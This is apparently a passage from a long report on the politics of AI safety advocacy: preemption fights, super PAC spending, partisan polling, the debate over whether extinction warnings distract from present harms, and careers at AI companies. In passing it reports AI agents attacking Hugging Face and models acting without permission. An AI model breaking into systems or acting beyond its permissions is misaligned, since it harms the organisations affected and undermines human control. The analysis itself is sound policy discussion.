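Safety advocates' state laws did give Congress something to override, but they also gave it a model for federal rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The June draft would have made the largest developers hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These provisions went further than California's SB 53, which requires no audits and has no daily fines.

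The attempts at preemption also provoked a backlash. When Trump signed his order in December 2025, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an executive order couldn't block states from regulating AI and that Florida would continue to do so (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

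### "A SICK conspiracy"

AI safety advocacy provoked a reaction from Trump in September 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that this was the third time in three days that he had dismissed calls for AI safety rules.

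Campaigning for AI safety probably didn't create the attitude behind Trump's post. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that Trump had long resisted AI oversight and feared that limits would help China overtake the United States. Investment in AI also accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term, and technology stocks slipped on the morning of his post.

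The reaction also depended heavily on who was asking. Vice President Vance said it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies begged the government to regulate them. A campaigner with nothing to sell might have aroused less suspicion, but would have found it harder to get the president's attention. The idea was not only a chief executive's, since employees had published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July.

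Fifteen days after the post, Trump signed the White House accord. Amodei's essay may have provoked the insults, but it may also have helped produce the accord. Before the signing, though, the essay had already become campaign material. Rahm Emanuel, a former Democratic mayor of Chicago, used it to accuse Trump of not paying attention.

### The election money

A super PAC is an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The AI industry's largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, the month after the Senate's 99–1 vote, and had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its largest named donors included Andreessen Horowitz's two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wants a light national law in place of state laws, and has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans.

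The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and hired Fairshake's former spokesman as one of two leaders, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). This is good evidence that the AI industry would have spent the money even without campaigning for AI safety. Crypto had no counterpart to the AI safety movement, yet Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, far more than Leading the Future did.

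Safety advocates did affect whom the money was used against. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Public First, a network that supports stricter rules, spent $15 million for him. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that half of the $80 million raised by the network's main group came from Anthropic. Bores lost in June, but the primary was crowded and nobody can tell how many votes either campaign moved.

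The victory over Bores then backfired on Leading the Future. It mobilised safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's own employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he wouldn't give again. Another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose Leading the Future.

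In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). These rates are weak evidence of which cause voters preferred, because Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in close races lost, according to WIRED reporting summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Its worst loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from the network and a super PAC linked to it.

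The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to The Intercept's analysis. Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. In Montana, a Republican backed by $877,000 of the industry's advertising won his primary by 30 points but lost in November.

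Spending didn't reliably win politicians' loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Fear is harder to measure, because a legislator who sees what happened to Bores and decides not to write a bill leaves no record of that decision. The money could therefore have weakened AI law even if it didn't win any close races.

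### Is AI safety becoming a Democratic cause?

American voters in both parties favour regulating AI. Eichen and colleagues asked them in April 2025 whether the government should strictly regulate it, and Fox News (2026) asked in May 2026 whether rules should put the public's interests ahead of innovation. The Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested support for a federal AI agency. YouGov asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, and an Associated Press-NORC poll asked almost the same question in the autumn (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covered only likely voters in Georgia.

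| Date | Poll | Share who agreed that | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Eichen and colleagues | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| May 2026 | Fox News | Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Program for Public Consultation | A federal agency should oversee AI | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| July 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
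| October 2026 | Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| October 2026 | Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | 21 |

The two polls about speed are the best comparison. Nearly the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in both (63% and 64%), but the gap between the parties was about twice as wide in October. Trump's quarrel with the AI executives came between the two polls, so he may have persuaded some Republicans. But two pollsters with different samples can easily differ by several points, and nobody seems to have asked the same people twice.

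Part of the gap predates all of these campaigns. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were already less supportive of AI regulation than Democrats in 2022 and 2023, although most Republican officials supported it by 2023. Republicans are usually warier of regulating business. Eichen and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties after controlling for ideology, age, income and other traits, but much of the difference between the parties is ideological, so controlling for ideology may hide part of the divide.

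Worry about AI used to be more common among Republicans, but by June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew Research Center figures in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Democrats and Republicans held similar views of AI companies in 2024, but Democrats have since turned sharply against them while Republicans have warmed to them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Some of this shift may be a reaction to the companies' closeness to Trump.

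Politicians are dividing over AI faster than voters are. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning in Texas and Ohio with campaigns that drew on anger about data centres. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure probably overstates the issue's importance, since people readily call a subject important when a pollster names it, and voters ranked AI fairly low in polls before the election. Electricity bills and jobs also contributed a lot to the result, so safety advocates don't deserve all the credit for it, or all the blame if Republicans resent it.

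If only Democrats supported AI safety, campaigners could win elections and still get no law before 2029. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so an AI safety law would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

There are signs that AI safety still has support in both parties. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House that month, with more than two dozen members and a Republican among its three leaders. But they also report that Lori Trahan, the Democrat rewriting the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. That would bring the bill closer to what safety advocates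 want but make it less likely to become law.

### Damage by association

Much of the money for AI safety work comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Its best-known donor in 2022 was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed that November, customers lost access to billions of dollars, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The staff of his charitable fund, which had funded AI safety projects, resigned within days and condemned any deception by FTX's leaders.

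The clearest damage from FTX's collapse was financial. Grants stopped, and the bankrupt company's lawyers tried to recover some of the money. Damage to reputation is harder to find. Rethink Priorities, a research group, estimated from a 2022 survey that only a few percent of Americans knew what effective altruism was, so most voters had no opinion of it to change. FTX had also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, but Amazon and Google still invested billions in the company the year after the collapse. Officials and journalists, however, knew far more than the public about FTX's connection to effective altruism, and the scandal gave critics an easy way to dismiss AI safety without discussing it.

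In October 2023 Politico examined a Washington policy fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service and funded by Open Philanthropy. Critics quoted in the article thought the network was steering Washington to focus on remote catastrophes and to adopt rules that would suit leading AI companies. Horizon describes its fellowship as nonpartisan, and its fellows work for the offices that host them. The suspicion that the network served company interests looks weaker after 2024, when groups close to Open Philanthropy supported SB 1047 and most of the leading companies fought it. Legislators might still reasonably want to know who pays their advisers.

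In 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, and asked about their funders and any links to Musk. Encode's Nathan Calvin said the subpoena also demanded his private messages about SB 53, and he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's funding was a fair question because it had taken Musk's side in the case. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The attempt to tie critics to an unpopular billionaire seems to have embarrassed OpenAI more than it hurt the nonprofits.

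### Do radical campaigners hurt moderate ones?

Some campaigners want to stop AI development altogether, and members of one group, StopAI, have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. A think tank that wants better audits might fear that officials will see it as an ally of these campaigners. It might also benefit if its own demands look reasonable by comparison, which social scientists call a positive radical flank effect.

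Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group, and the researchers varied the second group's tactics and demands. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

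A study of a real protest had a similar result. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group, because everyone surveyed had lived through the same week of news, so something else could have caused such a small change.

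Radical tactics look worse when researchers measure support for the cause as a whole. In six experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that people who read about extreme protests, such as blocking highways, identified less with the protesters and supported their movement less. Wasow (2020) studied the American civil rights era. Because people riot less in the rain, he used rainfall to separate the effect of violent protests in 1968 from other differences between counties. He estimated that the violence moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Peaceful protests earlier in the decade had raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties by 1.6% to 2.5%.

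None of these four studies concerned AI, but they suggest that a blockade of OpenAI's offices could raise support for a moderate think tank and lower it for AI safety in general. The think tank would benefit only if the public could tell it apart from the protesters. British newspaper readers had known of Friends of the Earth for fifty years before Just Stop Oil existed. Few Americans could name any AI safety group, so a voter who saw the blockade on the news might not know of a moderate group to compare with the protesters.

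## Does attention to one AI risk take attention from larger ones?

Campaigners have to choose which AI dangers to talk about, such as job loss or human extinction, and legislators have time for only a few AI bills a year. A campaign about one risk could therefore do harm by taking attention from a larger one. People who make this criticism disagree about which risk is larger.

### Two opposite complaints

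In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". O'Sullivan makes the same complaint more forcefully in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that a warehouse worker whose every movement an algorithm dictates is suffering now, while superintelligence is still a theory. In O'Sullivan's account, executives who warn of extinction present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, which makes questions about biased software or their treatment of workers seem minor. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but put its firmest duties on developers of very large models.

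People who fear a catastrophe make the reverse complaint, that present harms take attention from larger risks. Legislators naturally start with biased hiring programs and deepfakes, because these already have victims who can testify. They may never get to AI systems that could help someone start a pandemic, which have no victims yet. Rivalry with China can also draw attention away from catastrophic risk by making precautions look like handicaps. Some safety advocates add that Republican officials came to associate the word "safety" with policing bias, and then stopped listening to warnings about anything else. If these advocates are right about the danger, a catastrophe would also kill the people who are treated unfairly because of AI today.

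Both complaints assume that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument against extinction talk into steps and questions each of them. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distracts from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. (Anyone who welcomes faster AI would not count the investment as a harm anyway.)

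The two kinds of risk may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make catastrophes more likely or worse. A country flooded with AI-written falsehoods, for example, might handle a pandemic badly.

### Does reading about extinction make people worry less about bias?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

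Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. The last column is the probability of getting a result at least that large by chance, adjusted for the number of tests the researchers ran.

| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
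|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
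| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates for present harms is negative. It comes from the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this, and a rough calculation from its published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

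Participants thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe but rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that people were much more worried about present risks, but that difference is mainly about probability. The similar impact ratings are odd, since a catastrophe would threaten humanity as a whole. They may only mean that a scale ending at 10 can't show how much worse extinction would be.

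Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, praised the paper and said he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual minds from distraction among the groups that influence policy. Hoes and Gilardi tested only distraction in individuals. A survey respondent can give every risk a 9, but a senator has to choose which witnesses to call, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. Years of news coverage might also affect people more than five headlines do. The experiment was designed to test whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, so it provides little evidence about whether present harms distract from extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on political agendas, funding and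 regulators as open questions.

Narayanan doubts that policy groups have distracted from one another's causes either. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

### What officials write and say

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, counted which risks appear in 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026. This is a selection from their results:

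| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

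More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, which critics of extinction talk could cite in their favor. But AI pursuing its own goals, which is central to many extinction scenarios, comes up in only about one document in eighteen, roughly the same as inequality and worse jobs. Federal officials have written far more about ordinary security flaws than about either. The figure for competitive dynamics covers warnings about the dangers of competition, so it doesn't measure how many documents used China as a reason to hurry.

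An AI model did the sorting, and the researchers had compared its judgement with human reviewers' on only six documents. Many of the documents are proposals that never took effect. The collection also leaves out most general laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring, which apply whether or not an employer uses AI. A single total for six years can't show whether attention to one subject displaced attention to another. Researchers would need to see one subject shrink as the other grew, and then rule out other causes.

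State officials have paid even less attention to catastrophe. For *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of them, and cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm in 13%. No report discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the research sources used for comparison did. The state bills of 2025 had a similar emphasis. This suggests that talk of extinction did little to distract state legislators from present harms.

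The committees gave more space to AI's benefits than to any of its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each of the 18 reports from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly it discussed each subject, so a subject could score at most 36 in total. The benefits to government services scored 30 and the risks 21. For health, the scores were 23 and 17. The reports described how AI could help farmers but mentioned no risks to farming. Eleven of the committees had economic growth as one of their aims, which probably explains some of the difference.

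Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found a similar enthusiasm in six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses, many from technology companies, testified over 15 hours. Leach identified three ideas that companies put forward and senators adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead. Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

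Leach thinks these promises pushed present harms aside. They didn't help people who wanted to slow AI down either. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said a pause wasn't going to happen. But present harms did get time, since two of the six hearings dealt entirely with journalism and election deepfakes. Leach worked alone and looked for ideas that serve the industry. She did not measure how long senators spent on each subject, so her themes don't show how much time went to extinction.

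Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, believe the subject already steers policy and resources. One of their examples is that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023. But the EU then passed an AI Act with strict duties for hiring and lending, so she was evidently still paying attention to present harms. Bareis and colleagues also say that Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, which seems inconsistent with his firm's campaign against SB 1047.

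There is even less evidence about journalists and funders. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes large-scale research on how people discuss AI as a small field. One study it cites, by Fast and Horvitz, covered 30 years of the New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, as well as hopes for better health care. These findings don't show whether reporters wrote less about anything else.

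O'Sullivan writes that donors connected to effective altruism have put significant money into AI safety, but he gives no totals. Even a large total would not show whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. At least some funders responded to the excitement of 2023 by funding work on present harms. On the day Britain opened the first AI safety summit that November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to public-interest AI projects, including work on rights and jobs.

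### Which warnings make people act?

Campaigners also have to consider which risks the public will respond to. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. This method forced respondents to choose between messages, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require a choice.

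Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was worst or second-worst for most groups of respondents, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on public issues. They write that warnings of mortal danger moved them, which makes their report that such warnings don't move most people a little more credible. But the scores are only relative, so a message about extinction could still persuade someone who preferred the others. Three messages per theme is also very few, and one odd message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health.

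Nobody in the survey had to sign or write anything, either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message about jobs might therefore test well and still produce few letters to Congress.

The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues thought people responded weakly to existential risk partly because they had nothing in their experience to compare it with. News of AI agents breaking into a company may have changed that.

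### Winning a law on the wrong harm

People who mainly fear a catastrophe are more likely to win public support by campaigning about children, but the resulting law may do nothing about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot can help campaigners win independent audits, legal liability and safety tests before release, all of which could also reduce larger dangers. They admit that legislators might stop at "shallow interventions" such as age limits.

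Suppose a direct campaign for catastrophe testing has a 10% chance of success. Advocates could first campaign for a child-safety law, with a 50% chance of getting one, and return to the direct campaign if that fails. Let *q* be the share of child-safety laws that also require catastrophe testing. If a law without such testing ends all interest in AI, the total chance of getting testing is 0.5*q* + 0.05, which beats the direct campaign's 10% when *q* is above 10%. If a law without testing only halves the direct campaign's chances, *q* needs to be above about 5%. These figures are invented and leave out the value of protecting children, but they suggest that campaigning on the more popular issue can be worthwhile even if the resulting laws rarely include the broader measures.

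The harder problem may be what the law requires companies to test. Checking how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager does not show whether it could help someone make a virus. Legal access to models and a supply of trained auditors would help with both kinds of testing, so advocates have good reason to push for them even in a narrow bill. Advocates also need to be open about their wider aims, because a group that talks publicly about children but discusses extinction only in private is easy for opponents to discredit.

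Legislators can also address a vivid harm before a more diffuse one. Europe's Omnibus law banned AI-generated intimate imagery but postponed protections for job applicants and borrowers, though nobody has shown that the ban caused the delay. All of these harms are happening now, so present harms can compete with each other for legislators' attention, as well as with harms in the distant future.

### Britain's institute and the AI summits

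Britain is a case where one can check whether a government changed its priorities or only its vocabulary. In November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models for abilities useful to attackers, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

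Work on catastrophic risk continued under the new name. The institute launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025, and in August 2026 it was still reporting on models that acted without permission. It dropped bias, as critics of extinction talk might have feared, but gave more prominence to fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. The government tied the change to its plan for economic growth and announced it days after Vice President Vance had attacked AI regulation in Paris. Economic growth and Vance's opposition to regulation are likelier reasons for dropping bias than fear of extinction.

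The international AI summits changed more:

| Date | Summit | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, effects on society |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusion |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | People, planet and progress |

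At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Paris statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and Britain refused to sign it, partly because it included too little about national security. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Catastrophic risk received less attention at these later summits. Some of that attention went to jobs and the environment, but some also went to investment and the spread of AI, which the host governments wanted to promote.

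The summits had produced declarations and voluntary promises, so governments gave up little that was binding when they turned to other subjects. They also returned quickly to the subject of loss of control once it had happened. The White House accord and the incident channel with China both came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face.

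## Is it harmful to take a job at an AI company or in government?

Someone who has decided which AI risk matters most still has to decide where to work on it. Frontier AI companies offer high pay and access to the newest models, but they are building the systems that many applicants fear. A government job gives someone the power to make rules, but they may make bad ones.

### The case against company jobs

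The most detailed advice on the question is 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024). The charity's answer is "it's complicated". The main argument against these jobs is that the companies are competing to build very powerful AI quickly, and hire most of their staff to help. An engineer who makes training more efficient speeds up progress directly. A salesperson brings in money for the next training run, and a recruiter finds more engineers. The charity thinks the great majority of roles have this effect whatever the employee intends, and advises people to avoid them unless they strongly trust the company's leaders.

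The charity worried most about jobs that involve training larger models, and less about work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or building products with it. That distinction is now harder to defend, because a month after the revision OpenAI released o1, which showed how much a company could gain by training a model further to reason.

The argument assumes that faster progress is harmful, so it gives people who welcome faster progress no reason to turn the jobs down. The charity acknowledges that slowing progress could lead to a more sudden jump later or let careless companies take the lead.

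80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice. In the 2023 version, it guessed that many roles advancing AI's abilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. Koehler (2024), introducing the revision, wrote that events over the following year had made the charity more concerned. OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Altman, and several senior people had left its Superalignment team, reportedly because they never received the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised. The charity then stopped advertising OpenAI jobs other than security and direct safety work.

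### Safety, security and governance roles

80,000 Hours makes exceptions for technical safety research, some governance research, work on a company's own safety policies, and information security. It thinks people in these roles can reduce risk even if their employer increases it overall. For example, a security engineer who keeps thieves from copying a dangerous model is useful even at a reckless company, whereas a press officer is useful only if the company is trustworthy. Safety researchers also get stronger models and more computing power than they could easily find elsewhere, although their methods can make products more attractive as well as safer.

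A job title doesn't guarantee any of this. The charity has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles, and it warns that a role can change after someone accepts it.

A further problem for governance staff is that they help a company influence the rules it will have to obey. In late 2026, Anthropic circulated its draft federal AI bill. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, explains that under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary proved to one particular court that the model posed an imminent risk. The order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin understands why Anthropic doesn't want to give broad powers to the Trump administration, which it has fought with. But a person who joined Anthropic's policy team to strengthen regulation could have ended up promoting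 a bill that makes a reckless project harder to stop.

Experts don't agree on how to weigh all this. 80,000 Hours surveyed people in the field for its revision, and *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* reports that even those with similar views of the risks disagreed a lot about the jobs.

Its more recent advice is about what people can do once they are inside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a companion page to its video about OpenAI, tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives examples of people from OpenAI who used theirs, including current employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led to new commitments. Wiblin wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He thinks companies listen because they are afraid of losing the people they need. This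 is consistent with the charity's 2024 advice that hoping to change a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, because an employee can have influence worth using even if that influence wasn't a good enough reason to take the job.

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

A common defence of taking a harmful job is that the company would otherwise have hired someone else. This argument relies on replaceability, the degree to which another person would have done the same job about as well. Suppose a role has an effect of 100 units and the next candidate would do it 90% as well. Hiring the better candidate then changes the outcome by only 10 units, whether the role reduces risk or increases it. Anyone who uses this argument to excuse a harmful job therefore has to discount the benefit of a safety job in the same way.

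The result changes a lot with what the company would have done otherwise:

| If the applicant turns the job down | Effect with the applicant | Effect without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next candidate does it 90% as well | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| There is a 30% chance that the post stays empty | 100 | 63 | 37 |
| The post stays empty | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| In a safety role, the next candidate wrongly assures the company that a model is safe | 100 | −50 | 150 |

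80,000 Hours gives the replaceability argument little weight. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that companies are short of talented people, so a new recruit adds to the total amount of work instead of displacing someone. The charity considers the other effects too hard to estimate, and the table leaves out many of them, such as the chance that the rejected candidate may join a rival AI company or that the successful one may give up useful work elsewhere.

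Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from November 2026, describes good AI researchers as nearly irreplaceable and worth tens of millions of dollars each. If that is right, the researchers who could do the most to speed up AI are the least able to excuse taking a job by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Senior safety staff seem scarce too. Rogelberg (2025) reports that OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a "head of preparedness" to reduce harms from its technology.

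One expert the charity consulted made the related argument that one more researcher would add little to the field but might gain skills that later help safety a great deal. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more would increase the total by only a six-thousandth. But a six-thousandth of a very large harm could still outweigh what that person later contributes. The charity sees some merit in the argument but is wary of it, because people could use it to justify unethical work.

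Another objection is moral and doesn't depend on these sums. Even if the next candidate were exactly as good, so that turning down a harmful job would change nothing, many people would think it wrong to do the harm oneself. 80,000 Hours calls this a strong common-sense case for refusing. In 2023 it was unsure how far the principle applied to work that makes AI more capable, partly because many value systems treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. The objection also helps only people who already believe the job is harmful, so a safety researcher who can't tell whether her work does more good than harm still has to figure that out.

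### How a job can change the person

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that employees may come to take the risks less seriously without ever hearing a good argument for doing so. Most of their colleagues will be honest, but people who believe in a company's plans are more likely to work there. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, describes something similar in his own career. He writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor, so people can reason this way without owning company shares.

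Staff at Anthropic still seem worried, though. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned (both are quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. So working at an AI company may not change how dangerous people think AI is, but it may make them more willing to accept the danger.

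AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which makes it harder to leave because the shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Someone who receives $2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $1 million by leaving after two, or $3 million if the company has tripled in value by then. The cost of leaving rises as the company succeeds, and at a frontier AI company this may happen as its models become more dangerous. Former staff who keep their vested shares also have a reason not to say anything that would lower the price.

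Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Staff who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later led *AI 2027*, refused to sign when he left that spring, although he believed he was giving up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI ended the practice, released most former staff from the agreements and said it would not take back vested shares.

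These agreements harmed the people who signed them and could also have misled job applicants. An applicant could reasonably have taken it as a good sign that few former employees criticised OpenAI, when some of them were legally unable to do so. 80,000 Hours thinks a company could still find ways to pressure people not to act against its interests.

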